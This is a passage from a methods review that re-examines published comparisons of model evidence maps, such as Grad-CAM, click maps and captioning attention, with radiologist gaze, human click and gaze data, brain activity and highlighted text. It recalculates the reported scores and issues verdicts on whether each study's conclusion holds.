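Unlike outlines, which mark where disease is visible, gaze shows where radiologists searched for it. In *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021) used gaze recordings from five radiologists who each read the same 91 X-rays and dictated a report. They compared Grad-CAM maps with the average gaze of four radiologists at a time, and scored the fifth radiologist's gaze in the same way to set a human ceiling.

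One network was an ordinary convolutional network and the other had attention gates, extra layers that learn to emphasise parts of the image. Grad-CAM makes a separate map for each disease, but the radiologists were looking for every disease at once, so the maps below are averages over all 14 labels. The baseline was a plain outline of the lungs and the area between them.

| Map | Pearson correlation | Shuffled correlation | AUC | Shuffled AUC |
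|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another radiologist's gaze | 0.632 | 0.028 | 0.790 | 0.558 |
| Lung outline | 0.637 | −0.187 | 0.735 | 0.506 |
| Grad-CAM, ordinary network | 0.437 | −0.067 | 0.696 | 0.522 |
| Grad-CAM, network with attention gates | 0.343 | 0.029 | 0.678 | 0.529 |

The lung outline matches the radiologists' gaze as well as another radiologist's gaze does when measured by ordinary correlation. Radiologists look over the lungs in every patient, so a map can score well without showing anything about the particular X-ray. The shuffled scores correct for this by comparing each map with the average gaze over all the X-rays, aligned to the position of the lungs. Both the Grad-CAM maps and the radiologists then score close to chance (0 for correlation and 0.5 for AUC).

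Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues conclude that, after this correction, Grad-CAM can be as similar to a radiologist's gaze as another radiologist's gaze. The shuffled correlations of 0.029 and 0.028 support this, but the shuffled AUCs do not. The better network's AUC was 0.529 and the radiologists' was 0.558, and their 95% intervals do not overlap. The network's score was only half as far above chance (0.5) as the radiologists' score.

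The two nearly equal shuffled correlations also do not show that the maps resemble human gaze equally well. The shuffled correlation is a map's correlation with gaze on this X-ray minus its correlation with average gaze. Calculated from the table, it is 0.632 − 0.604 = 0.028 for a radiologist and 0.343 − 0.314 = 0.029 for Grad-CAM, even though the radiologist's correlation with gaze on this X-ray is much higher. A map of random noise would score 0 − 0 = 0, which is almost as high as either.

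The choice of score also reverses the ranking of the two networks. The network with attention gates scores clearly lower than the ordinary one on Pearson correlation but clearly higher on shuffled correlation. The claim that attention gates make a network's maps more human-like therefore depends on using a score that discounts the places where radiologists usually look. On AUC and shuffled AUC, the networks are too close to rank with confidence.

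Shuffled AUC was slightly higher on the 74 X-rays with an abnormality, at 0.538 for the network with attention gates and 0.566 for radiologists. On the 17 normal X-rays, the network scored 0.497, which is about chance. Agreement specific to the X-ray therefore seems to depend on the X-ray showing an abnormality.

### Counting images without a correct detection

In *MedicalPatchNet*, Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2025) changed which images counted towards the average IoU. MedicalPatchNet is a classifier that divides an X-ray into an 8 × 8 grid of patches, scores each patch separately and averages the results. Its evidence map shows the patch scores, so each patch's exact contribution to the answer is known. It classified images about as accurately as EfficientNetV2-S, a standard network that processes the whole image at once.

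The team compared both networks' maps on CheXlocalize. MedicalPatchNet has a raw map, which shows the patch scores, and a scaled map, which multiplies those scores by the predicted probability of the disease.

| Score | MedicalPatchNet, scaled | MedicalPatchNet, raw | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Eigen-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IoU, true positives only | 0.168 | 0.164 | 0.227 | **0.238** | 0.215 |
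| IoU, including false positives and false negatives | **0.069** | 0.056 | 0.052 | 0.054 | 0.049 |
| Hit rate | 0.471 | **0.485** | 0.376 | 0.325 | 0.303 |

A true positive here is an X-ray with the disease on which the method marked a region. A false positive is an X-ray without the disease on which it marked a region, and a false negative is an X-ray with the disease on which it marked none. Both kinds of error have an IoU of 0, so including them lowers every method's average, but it lowers the three other methods' averages much more than MedicalPatchNet's.

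Suppose one method has an average IoU of 0.24 on 20 true positives and makes 60 errors, each scored as zero. Its average over all 80 cases is 0.06. A second method has an average IoU of 0.17 on 20 true positives and makes 28 errors, so its average over all 48 cases is about 0.07. The second method has the higher overall average because it makes fewer errors, although its regions match the disease less well on the true positives.

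Wienholt and colleagues argue that the wider average is more relevant to clinics because misleading maps matter most when the model is wrong. That is a good reason to report it, but the wider average mixes the ability to decide when to mark something with the ability to mark the right place. Only the average over true positives measures placement alone, and MedicalPatchNet's maps score worst on it. The IoU averages also have no confidence intervals, and MedicalPatchNet leads by only 0.015 on the wider average.

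MedicalPatchNet has a higher average hit rate than Grad-CAM (0.485 against 0.376), but its advantage is less clear than those figures suggest. The averages give each of the ten findings equal weight, and MedicalPatchNet's raw map beats Grad-CAM on only four. Two of the four are rare in the CheXlocalize test set, which has only 14 X-rays with lung lesions and 10 with pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung). A third is "support devices", such as tubes and pacemakers, which are not a disease.

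Across the nine findings other than support devices, the average hit rate, weighted by the number of X-rays, is about 0.38 for the raw map, 0.41 for Grad-CAM and 0.48 for the scaled map. The scaled map also beats Grad-CAM on nine of the ten findings and nearly ties on the other. The hit-rate conclusion therefore holds for the scaled map, but the raw map's lead depends on how the findings are averaged.

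IoU and hit rate also rank methods applied to the same network differently. Grad-CAM++ scores slightly higher than Grad-CAM on IoU for true positives but lower on hit rate (0.325 versus 0.376). A finding such as an enlarged heart can produce this difference because, as Wienholt and colleagues point out, people outline the whole heart, while maps tend to mark the edges that best distinguish an enlarged heart from a normal one.

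### Maps at new hospitals

Chapagai and colleagues trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on X-rays from one hospital, then tested them on X-rays from that hospital, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. On the 520 Stanford findings that radiologists had also located, the hit rates were 0.575 for the convolutional network, 0.381 for the transformer and 0.888 for the radiologists. These differences are many times larger than the sampling error.

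The convolutional network also led across all the annotated findings at each site:

| Images | Findings | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH, the training hospital | 191 | 0.487 | 0.188 |
| Stanford | 827 | 0.541 | 0.368 |
| Hanoi | 1,243 | 0.327 | 0.224 |

The convolutional network's lead in hit rate depends on which findings are counted. At Stanford, it was 0.17 for all annotated findings. For findings that each network had detected, it grew to 0.54, because the convolutional network's hit rate rose to 0.687 and the transformer's fell to 0.151.

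The result may be due more to Grad-CAM than to the transformer. For the transformer, the share of evidence that Grad-CAM placed on the chest correlated only weakly with the shares from LIME and SHAP, which don't depend on the network's last feature maps. LIME and SHAP agreed with each other much better. Another map method might therefore show a smaller gap between the networks.

The hit rates also combine very different findings. The convolutional network's hit rate was 0.964 for enlarged hearts at the NIH but 0.053 for thickening of the lung's lining in Hanoi. Qiu's results suggest that position alone could account for much of the higher rate, but Chapagai and colleagues did not compare their hit rates with a position null.

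The main question was whether a map of the model's evidence could reveal that a diagnosis was wrong. Each map's score was the share of the evidence on the chest divided by the chest's share of the image, so evenly spread evidence would score 1. The convolutional network's typical score was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct and incorrect detections. Adding the score to an error detector based on the model's confidence never raised the detector's AUC by more than 0.011.

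With LIME and SHAP maps, as with Grad-CAM, concentration on the chest was uninformative or slightly misleading at the NIH and somewhat informative in Hanoi. The finding that a plausible map does not reliably identify a correct diagnosis therefore doesn't depend on one map method. But the test used the whole chest as its reference, so it does not show whether agreement with an outline of the disease would be more reliable.

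### Multimodal language models

Gosai and colleagues asked GPT-4, GPT-5 and MedGemma, a smaller language model trained for medical tasks, to locate disease on chest X-rays from CheXlocalize. They drew an 8 × 8 grid over each X-ray, told the model which disease was present, and asked for the cell where it was most prominent. An answer normally counted as a hit if at least half of the cell lay inside the radiologists' outline.

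The answers are not evidence maps. They show where a model places a disease when asked, and may differ from what it would use to make the diagnosis. The average hit rates, with Saporta and colleagues' results for Grad-CAM and radiologists, were:

| Findings | Radiologists | Grad-CAM | GPT-5 | GPT-4 | MedGemma | Random cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 80.1% | 59.9% | 49.7% | 39.1% | 17.7% | 11.9% |
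| Without the two central findings | 75.4% | 52.5% | 40.8% | 24.4% | 12.7% | 10.2% |

The two central findings are an enlarged heart and an enlarged mediastinum, the area between the lungs. GPT-4 had hit rates of 89.1% and 92.3% on them, and its answers for an enlarged heart were consistently near the middle of the image. It often chose a central cell for fluid in the lungs too, but its hit rate for that finding was only 42.2%. Removing the two central findings lowers GPT-4's score more than any other model's, but the models' ranking stays the same.

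The random cell is too weak a baseline to show that GPT-4 recognised an enlarged heart's position in each patient. A fixed central cell would be a better comparison. When the researchers first set MedGemma to give its most likely answer, it came close to being such a baseline, choosing one of two neighbouring cells near the centre 96.7% of the time. They used a more random setting for the reported results.

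The comparison with Grad-CAM and radiologists is slightly uneven because their hit rates required only a single point to fall inside the disease outline. A point near the edge could count as a hit even if less than half of the surrounding cell was inside. This may make the language models look somewhat worse, but it is unlikely to explain the 30-point gap between GPT-5 and the radiologists.

Giving each model three examples raised the averages to 52.1% for GPT-5, 40.8% for GPT-4 and 32.0% for MedGemma. The order was again unchanged, although MedGemma's large gain shows that its original score partly reflected difficulty with the task format. In a radiologist's review of the misses, 6.3% of GPT-5's answers were in an anatomically implausible place, compared with 18.0% of GPT-4's. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so these results are not an estimate of what current models can do.

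### Verdicts

"Untested" means that the relevant comparison is missing, even if the original result is statistically strong.

| Conclusion | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence maps locate disease less well than radiologists on average | Holds | Grad-CAM is worse on IoU and hit rate, and beats position nulls on fewer findings |
| They do so for atelectasis | Flips | Grad-CAM is better on IoU and much worse on hit rate |
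| High average scores show that CAM and Grad-CAM locate disease in each patient | Weakens | They beat position nulls on only two to four of seven ChestX-ray14 findings |
| PACE locates disease better than CAM and Grad-CAM | Flips | It goes from first to last when the box rule changes |
| Grad-CAM matches radiologists' gaze as well as another radiologist does | Flips | It does so on shuffled correlation but not on shuffled AUC |
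| Attention gates make maps more like radiologists' gaze | Flips | The ordinary network leads on Pearson correlation and trails on shuffled correlation |
| MedicalPatchNet's maps overlap disease better than Grad-CAM's | Flips | They lead only when false positives and false negatives count |
| MedicalPatchNet's highest point is on the disease more often than Grad-CAM's | Holds for the scaled map, weakens for the raw map | The raw map's lead depends on giving rare findings equal weight |
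| A convolutional network's maps find disease more often than a transformer's at new hospitals | Holds on hit rate, untested with other map methods | Grad-CAM may be a poor method for the transformer |
| Language models locate disease less well than Grad-CAM and radiologists | Holds for the models tested | The order is the same without the central findings and with examples in the prompt |
| GPT-4 can tell where an enlarged heart is in each patient | Untested | The study has no fixed central baseline |

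## Object recognition and image description: conclusions re-examined

The chest X-ray studies each compared a few networks. For everyday photographs, researchers can compare dozens or hundreds, which lets them test whether more accurate networks rely more on the same evidence as people.

In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) compared 84 networks with people on ImageNet photographs. They concluded that, beyond a certain accuracy, the better a network was at naming objects, the less its evidence maps agreed with people's.

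### Agreement with click maps

The human reference came from ClickMe, an online game. A player marks the parts of a photograph that matter for recognising the object, and a neural network tries to name the object from those parts alone. Each pixel's value in the human map is the probability that players chose it. The maps therefore record which parts people judged useful for recognising the object, not where they looked. Players mostly chose parts of objects, such as an animal's face.

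Fel and colleagues mapped the networks' attention with input gradients, which work the same way for every network design. For each image, they calculated the Spearman correlation between the human and network maps. They then averaged these correlations over images and divided the result by 0.66, the correlation between the average maps of random halves of the players.

DenseNet-121 scored highest, at 38% of this ceiling, or a raw correlation of about 0.25. ConvNeXt, the most accurate network at 85.8%, scored only 22%. BagNet-33, with an accuracy of 63%, also scored 22%, so the claimed decline applies only to networks more accurate than DenseNet-121.

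Dividing every score by 0.66 doesn't affect the trend, but it makes the level of agreement look higher. The 0.66 ceiling is the correlation between the averages of two half-groups of players, while each network is compared with the average of all players, which is more reliable. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of the full average as 2 × 0.66 / 1.66 = 0.80. A map that perfectly reproduced the players' shared pattern would therefore correlate with the full average at √0.80 = 0.89. DenseNet-121 reaches 28% of that value.

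The level of agreement looks even worse when compared with a centre-map control. The control is the average of all the ClickMe maps, which is brightest in the middle, probably because ImageNet photographs usually have the object there. Although this average is the same for every photograph, it matched the human maps at least as well as the evidence maps from 42 of the 84 networks did. A partial correlation that controls for the centre map would show whether the decline in agreement with accuracy is specific to the objects in each photograph.

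### Whether the decline is real

In their graphs, Fel and colleagues highlight a Pareto frontier, the set of networks that no other network beats on both accuracy and agreement. Such a frontier always slopes downwards, whatever the overall trend. Suppose five networks have accuracies of 60%, 70%, 75%, 80% and 85%, and agreement scores of 10%, 20%, 38%, 35% and 30%. Across all five, the correlation between accuracy and agreement is 0.81. But only the last three networks are on the frontier, and among them agreement falls as accuracy rises.

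Starting the comparison at DenseNet-121 creates a similar problem because that network has the highest agreement of all, so every more accurate network must have lower agreement. A correlation between accuracy and agreement would be better evidence if it covered all networks above an accuracy threshold chosen in advance and came with a confidence interval.

The decline does survive several other checks:

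- **Coarser maps.** Gradient maps are speckled, and noise lowers a correlation. If the newest networks simply had noisier maps, averaging neighbouring pixels should shrink their disadvantage. Fel, Felipe and colleagues, in *Aligning human and machine vision*, the supplement to the main paper, reduced the maps by factors of 4 and 16 and still found the trade-off.
- **Another set of human maps.** In Clicktionary, an earlier version of the game, both players are people. Its maps cover only 200 images but are more reliable, and they showed a similar trade-off. This check used the same gradient maps and the same score.
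- **A timed test.** Fel and colleagues showed 199 people photographs with between 1% and 100% of the important pixels visible. The participants had 550 milliseconds to decide whether each showed an animal. The networks classified the same images. The team then compared how quickly accuracy rose as more pixels became visible. BagNet-33 was closest to people, and networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to be further away.

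The timed test is the most informative of these checks because it doesn't use an evidence map of the network, so its result cannot be an artefact of gradients or of Spearman correlation. But it measures how people and networks use the visible features, not which features they rely on in a complete photograph.

Which networks look human-like also depends on which of the three datasets is used. Among networks not trained to match people, agreement on ClickMe correlated at 0.77 with agreement on Clicktionary and at 0.51 with agreement on the timed test. The correlation between Clicktionary and the timed test was 0.21, which was not significant.

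Some of the same researchers later re-tested the claim in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025), using a larger and newer collection of networks and smoothed gradients. Agreement with ClickMe rose with accuracy up to a ResNet-50 trained to resist deliberately misleading images, then fell steeply. The paper reports that this network captured about 50% of the variance in the human maps. DenseNet-121's 38% is a ratio of correlations, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Squaring that ratio gives about 14% of the variance that players share.

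The re-test supports the direction of the trend, but it still used gradients and correlations. Spearman correlation gives weight to the order of every pixel, including those in the background. Suppose people rank ten cells from most to least important. If a network agrees on the top two but puts the other eight in reverse order, its Spearman correlation with people is −0.02, even though its strongest evidence is in the same place as theirs. If newer networks differ from people mainly in how they order the background, the hit rate or inside share might not fall as accuracy rises, but neither study settles whether this is the case.

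### Training a network to match people

Fel and colleagues also trained networks to agree with people, using a "neural harmonizer" that penalizes differences between a network's gradient maps and the ClickMe maps. A vision transformer's agreement rose from 28.7% to 72.6% of the human ceiling, and its ImageNet accuracy rose by 4%.

The gain disappears when the evidence map comes from attention rollout, which gives a correlation with ClickMe of 0.393 for the ordinary transformer and 0.38 for the harmonized one. Fel and colleagues suggest that the training changed how the transformer combines visual information but not where its attention goes. Alternatively, training directly on gradient maps may have changed those maps more than it changed the model's use of evidence, as Dembinsky and colleagues found for clothing. The timed test favours a real change in the model, since the harmonized transformer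 also became more like people on that task without being trained on it.

Rollout also raises a question about the trend across networks, because gradients may understate how well transformers, which are among the newer designs, agree with people. The ordinary transformer's 0.393 with rollout is well above its gradient correlation, which was about 0.19 before division by the ceiling. But rollout isn't a fair replacement for gradients, because it doesn't depend on the class and can't score convolutional networks. Repeating the comparison with a method that works for both kinds of network, such as occlusion, would help.

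### Captioning models and human gaze

Image captioning adds a decoder, which writes the description one word at a time, to the encoder that processes the image. Christian and colleagues trained four models by pairing each of two encoders with each of two decoders. The encoders were a convolutional network (CNN) and a vision transformer (ViT). The decoders were a Transformer and an LSTM, an older design that carries a running memory from word to word.

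In the description task, the models described the whole scene, and in the social task, they said what a person in the image was paying attention to. The team recorded the gaze of 22 people doing the description task and 27 doing the social task, on the same 200 photographs. For each model, the team averaged the decoder's attention over all the words it produced, on a grid of 14 × 14 patches.

Christian and colleagues concluded that the choice of decoder matters most and that LSTM decoders match human gaze better. The table gives Spearman correlations as percentages of the agreement between pairs of people, before and after removing the correlation that maps and gaze share with a centre map:

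| Model | Description | Description, centre bias removed | Social | Social, centre bias removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN–LSTM | 89% | 54% | 89% | 68% |
| ViT–LSTM | 83% | 63% | 81% | 66% |
| CNN–Transformer | 61% | 48% | 74% | 54% |
| ViT–Transformer | 48% | 36% | 57% | 52% |
| Molmo 7B-D | 94% | 89% | 86% | 78% |
| Centre map | 94% | −3% | 74% | −2% |

Molmo is a much larger model trained on other data, which the team included for comparison.

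The LSTM's lead doesn't depend on using Spearman correlation. Each LSTM model also beat the Transformer model with the same encoder on five other scores: Pearson correlation, histogram intersection (SIM), normalised scanpath saliency (NSS), AUC-Judd and shuffled AUC. The difference was significant in all 20 comparisons (five scores, two encoders and two tasks). The LSTM models also stayed ahead after blurring.

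The way the team chose the maps favoured the Transformers. Each Transformer decoder has 32 sets of attention weights, and the team reported the one that best matched human gaze, testing the choice on separate images. An LSTM decoder has only one set, which makes the LSTM's win more convincing. But the Transformer decoders are larger and deeper, so the comparison can't separate the effect of decoder type from the effect of size.

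### Maps that are almost flat

The LSTM models match the places where people look, but they barely favour those places over the rest of the image. Christian and colleagues measured this with entropy, scaled so that 1 is a uniform map and 0 is a single peak. They also converted it to the number of patches that would give the same entropy if attention were spread evenly over them:

| | Entropy | Equivalent number of patches, out of 196 |
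|---|---|---|
| People | 0.55–0.62 | 18–26 |
| CNN–Transformer | 0.86–0.90 | 91–118 |
| ViT–Transformer | 0.91–0.95 | 121–148 |
| Both LSTM models | 0.999 | 195 |

An entropy of 0.999 means that individual patch weights typically differ from the average by only about 10%. If human-likeness were measured by how closely the concentration of a model's attention matches people's, both Transformer decoders would be more human-like than both LSTM decoders.

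Only SIM could have detected this, because the other five agreement scores are the same for a map and a flattened copy of it.

SIM also ranked the LSTM models first, but it penalises flat maps only lightly. In the earlier example of ten cells, people looked at two, and the human map has a value of 0.34 in each of those and 0.04 elsewhere. A uniform map has a SIM of 0.52 because it covers part of every peak, while a map as sharp as the human one but with both peaks in the wrong cells has a SIM of 0.40.

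The LSTM's win on six scores is therefore strong evidence about how the models rank places, but not about how much weight they give each one. Christian and colleagues recognise this and report both results. They also suggest that flat maps may have an advantage because people explore a photograph before describing it, and a map that covers most of the image accounts for some of that exploration.

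The LSTM models came closer than the Transformer models to matching how much human attention changes between the two tasks. The correlation between the maps for the two tasks was 0.66 for people, 0.75 and 0.77 for the LSTM models, and 0.34 and 0.35 for the Transformer models. Christian and colleagues describe Transformer attention as changing between tasks, as human attention does, but by this measure it changed more than human attention, while LSTM attention changed less. Noise in the gaze recordings would lower the human correlation, so the true human value may be even closer to the LSTM values.

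### Encoders after removing centre bias

With an LSTM decoder, the CNN encoder scores 89% on the description task and the ViT encoder scores 83%. Removing centre bias reverses the ranking, with the ViT at 63% and the CNN at 54%.

The ranking reverses after controlling for centre bias because more of CNN–LSTM's agreement with gaze came from favouring the middle of the image. On average, its maps had a correlation of 0.55 with the centre map, compared with 0.41 for ViT–LSTM's maps and 0.233 for gaze. Putting these values and the raw scores of 0.222 for CNN–LSTM and 0.206 for ViT–LSTM into the partial correlation formula gives about 0.12 and 0.125, respectively. The reported values, calculated for each image and person separately, are 0.109 and 0.128.

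Christian and colleagues did not report a significance test for the reversed difference, but sampling error is unlikely to explain it, because it is slightly larger than the original difference (0.019 against 0.016), which was significant. On the social task, the CNN's lead over the ViT shrinks from 8 percentage points to 2. With Transformer decoders, the CNN stays ahead on both tasks.

The decoder result is more robust. LSTM models still lead in all four comparisons after the correction, although the difference between CNN–LSTM and CNN–Transformer on the description task is no longer significant (p = 0.055).

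Removing centre bias also undermines a claim about model size. Christian and colleagues note that CNN–LSTM, with about 63 million parameters, matched gaze about as well as Molmo, which has 7 billion. On the raw scores, Molmo is 5 points ahead on one task and 3 points behind on the other. With centre bias removed, Molmo leads by 35 points on the first task and 10 on the second.

For the claim that an encoder finds what people look at in a particular scene, the corrected scores are the better evidence.

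### Tuning a transformer on gaze

Captioning models learn where to attend from words, but in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, Knights (2026) trained a model's attention directly on human data. The model was a vision transformer that classifies photographs, and the maps of human attention came from SALICON, a dataset that uses mouse movements as a substitute for eye tracking. Training changed only the self-attention weights. It pushed the model's attention rollout towards the human maps while keeping the summary token, which the classifier uses, close to its original value.

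On 5,000 separate photographs, the tuned model agreed with people better than the original model did on Pearson, NSS, AUC-Judd, KL divergence and SIM. Its classification accuracy stayed about the same.

As a control, Knights trained another copy of the model on the same human maps but paired each photograph with a map from a different photograph. This copy could learn centre bias, the tendency of people to look near the middle, but not what they look at in a given scene. The tuned model beat it on all five scores, so the gain can't come only from centre bias.

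The improvement in concentration was much smaller. Knights measured this and two other human tendencies, a preference for people and animals over other things and for small objects over large ones. Each preference is the difference in average attention density between the two kinds of region:

| Measure | People | Original model | Tuned model | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, in bits | 14.99 | 15.42 | 15.38 | 10% |
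| Preference for people and animals | 0.077 | 0.021 | 0.029 | 14% |
| Preference for small objects | 0.030 | −0.007 | 0.009 | 43% |

The copy trained on mismatched maps closed 3%, 7% and 18% of these gaps, so some of the progress didn't depend on what was in each photograph. All the differences between the tuned and original models were statistically significant, but with thousands of images even a very small difference can be significant. Researchers who claim that tuning makes attention "human-like" should therefore report the share of the gap closed as well as the p-value.

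SIM and KL are sensitive to how concentrated a map is, and both improved. They also improve when a map's peaks move to better places, so their improvement is compatible with the small change in entropy. Training minimised KL, so an improvement in KL was the most likely result.

Entropy depends on how the researchers make the human maps. The highest possible entropy for Knights's 224 × 224 maps is 15.61 bits, so the human value is 96% of the maximum. In Christian and colleagues' study, the human value was 55–62% of the maximum. The difference is most likely because SALICON's maps combine several viewers, while the captioning study measured individual viewers. The amount of blur also affects entropy. Sharpness can therefore be compared within each study but not between them.

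Applying a similar procedure to ResNet-50, a convolutional network, made agreement worse on all five scores. Its Pearson correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.11, and its ImageNet accuracy from 80.3% to 68.7%. Knights suggests that transformers are better suited to such tuning because their attention is a separate component. But the ResNet-50 experiment also used a different evidence map (Grad-CAM), learning rate and balance between the two training goals, and any of these differences could have caused the failure.

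The transformer result also does not show that the tuned model uses more human-like evidence to classify photographs. Training kept the summary token close to its original value, so attention could move without much effect on the answer. Researchers could test this by covering the regions where attention increased and checking whether the answer changes more than it did before tuning.

### Agreement on location and other kinds of alignment

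Models can also resemble people in their errors, in which objects they treat as alike, or in how their internal activity responds to images. *How Aligned Are Different Alignment Metrics?* (Ahlert, Klein and colleagues, 2024) examined whether models that score well on one such measure also score well on others. Most of its data came from Brain-Score, a public benchmark that compares models with recordings from the visual system and with behaviour. It added Fel and colleagues' click-map score and a test based on which of three pictures people pick as the odd one out.

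Agreement on click maps had no significant correlation with any other measure. This is weak evidence that the measures are unrelated, because only 42 models had scores on all of them. Ahlert and colleagues required a p-value below 0.0009 to allow for the number of comparisons. With 42 models, that requires a correlation of about 0.49, so they could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The sample was also less varied than its size suggests, because all 42 models were convolutional networks and 13 were versions of a single design, MobileNetV2.

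By contrast, Fel and colleagues' timed test had a clearly significant correlation of 0.51 with click-map agreement, across a larger set of networks that included transformers. The test used human maps to choose which pixels to show, which may explain why it is more closely related to click maps than the other behavioural measures are. Agreement on location seems to give some information about behaviour, but not enough to replace measuring it.

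Ahlert and colleagues also show that the method of averaging can change which models look most human-like. Brain-Score takes a plain average of a neural score and a behavioural score. Because the behavioural scores vary much more between models, they largely determine the overall ranking. The two models ranked highest overall were 71st and 75th on the neural score.

Suppose behavioural scores have a standard deviation of 0.15 and neural scores have one of 0.03. Model A scores 0.60 on behaviour and 0.40 on neural data, and Model B scores 0.45 and 0.50. Model A has the higher plain average, 0.50 against 0.475. If both scores are standardised first, Model B has the higher average, because it leads by 3.3 standard deviations on neural data and trails by 1 on behaviour.

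On the real data, standardising the scores before averaging them produced a ranking that correlated at 0.92 with the original, while averaging each model's ranks produced one that correlated at only 0.47. A single agreement score that averaged IoU, hit rate and NSS would have the same problem.

Comparing attention maps with brain activity instead of gaze can also change the conclusion. Christian and colleagues used their captioning models' maps to predict brain activity in eight people who had viewed about 1,000 photographs. The choice of encoder affected the predictions and the decoder had no overall effect (p = 0.86), the reverse of the gaze result. With a CNN encoder, however, the Transformer decoder's maps predicted brain activity better than the LSTM's. The regression gives each patch its own weight, so a flat map is penalised little if its small variations are informative. The people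 in the scanner also kept their eyes on the centre of the screen, unlike those in the gaze study. The two comparisons therefore measure different things, and their results don't contradict each other.

More recent studies find that similarity to the brain depends heavily on the measure:

- Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, compared 47 vision models with brain scans of ten people watching short videos. One measure fits a regression that predicts brain activity from the model's activity. On this measure, the best models matched a person's brain as well as another person's brain did, or better. The other measure checks whether the model and the brain respond similarly to the same pairs of videos, and on it the models showed no such sign of reaching the human level. One family of models came first on both measures, but for most brain regions several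 very different models were too close to the leader to separate.
- *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* reviews earlier work on whether better or larger models are more like people. Brain-Score rose with ImageNet accuracy and then levelled off. Studies that compared the similarity structure of responses found either no improvement with model size or a negative link with complexity.
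- Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, trained versions of one network with different mixtures of two goals, classifying images and modelling what images look like. On the ClickMe score, the most human-like version gave 30% of the weight to modelling images. For matching how uncertain people are about ambiguous images, the best version gave it 80%.

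Linsley and colleagues also report a trend in neural data similar to the one for click maps. Networks predicted the activity of neurons in a monkey's object-recognition area better as their ImageNet accuracy rose to about 70%, and worse beyond that. This fits the idea that the most accurate networks use different features from primates. But Ahlert and colleagues found no significant link between click-map agreement and neural fit across individual models, so the similar trends don't show that neural fit falls because agreement on location does.

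*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) recommends using several complementary measures of brain similarity. For evidence maps, such a set would include at least one score that is sensitive to how concentrated the map is, one that controls for centre bias, and one behavioural test that doesn't use a map.

### Verdicts

| Conclusion | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Beyond a certain accuracy, better classifiers agree less with click maps | Holds for gradient maps and correlation, untested with other methods and scores | A later test with smoothed gradients and a timed test without evidence maps found the same direction |
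| Training on click maps makes a vision transformer's evidence more human-like | Weakens | The large gain on gradient maps disappears with attention rollout, though the timed test also improved |
| LSTM decoders match where people look better than Transformer decoders | Holds | They lead on six scores, after blurring and after removing centre bias |
| LSTM decoders' attention is more human-like overall | Flips | Their maps are almost flat, and Transformer decoders are closer to people in concentration |
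| With an LSTM decoder, a CNN encoder matches gaze better than a ViT | Flips for descriptions, weakens for the social task | The CNN model owes more of its score to the centre of the image |
| A small captioning model matches gaze as well as Molmo | Flips | Molmo is well ahead on both tasks once centre bias is removed |
| Tuning on gaze makes a vision transformer's attention more like people's | Holds in direction | All five scores improve, but 90% of the gap in entropy remains |
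| Transformers are better suited to such tuning than convolutional networks | Untested | The two experiments also differed in map method and training settings |
| Agreement on click maps is unrelated to other kinds of alignment | Weakens | The test had only 42 models, and a larger comparison found a link with the timed test |

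## Highlighted text and evidence boxes given by language models

When a model classifies a text, its evidence is a set of words, and the human reference is usually a passage that a person has highlighted. Comparing the two raises the same problems of size, thresholds and chance as comparing regions of an image. Language models can also provide another kind of evidence by quoting the words that support their answer or giving the coordinates of a box in a picture.

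DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, combined seven collections of highlighted texts into one benchmark and proposed three agreement scores, which newer toolkits such as *EvalxNLP* (2025) still offer. The scores treat a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words:

- **Token F1** is Dice computed on tokens instead of pixels.
- **Span F1**, which the benchmark calls "IOU F1", compares unbroken runs of marked tokens. A run marked by the model counts as a match if its IoU with a run marked by a person is above 0.5. Precision and recall then count matched runs, and F1 combines them.
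- **Area under the precision-recall curve** uses the model's values for all the tokens, so it needs no cut.

The last score has a different chance level for each collection. On film reviews, LIME scored 0.280 and random values scored 0.259. On commonsense questions, LIME scored higher, at 0.544, but this was below the 0.594 for random values.

### One phrase under three scores

Take the sentence "The plot is thin, but the film is an absolute joy from start to finish." A person highlights the last seven words as evidence that the review is positive. Three models mark different words:

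| Words marked by the model | Token precision | Token recall | Token F1 | Span F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "absolute joy", "start", "finish" | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0 |
| "absolute joy from start" | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| "but the film is an absolute joy from start to finish" | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

The first two models each mark four of the seven words and nothing else, so their token scores are equal. But the first model's words form three separate runs, and the longest has an IoU of 2 / 7 = 0.29 with the human phrase. The second model's words form one run with an IoU of 4 / 7 = 0.57, which counts as a match. If that model had left out "start", its IoU would have been 0.43 and its span F1 would have dropped to 0.

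The area under the precision-recall curve depends on how the first model ranks the words it didn't mark. The area is 1.00 if the model ranks "an", "from" and "to" next, and 0.75 if it ranks them last of all the words in the sentence.

Span F1 works for testing whether a model can show a reader a usable quotation, but it is too strict for testing whether the model relied on the right words, since "absolute joy" alone is enough to show that the review is positive.

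### Rankings that change between token and span scores

DeYoung and colleagues' own results contain reversals. One of their models selects individual words and answers from those alone. Another selects whole sentences.

| Texts | Model | Span F1 | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | Selects words | 0.271 | **0.456** |
| Reading comprehension | Selects sentences | **0.416** | 0.412 |
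| Film reviews | Selects words, trained on highlights | **0.124** | 0.285 |
| Film reviews | Selects words, trained without highlights | 0.012 | **0.322** |

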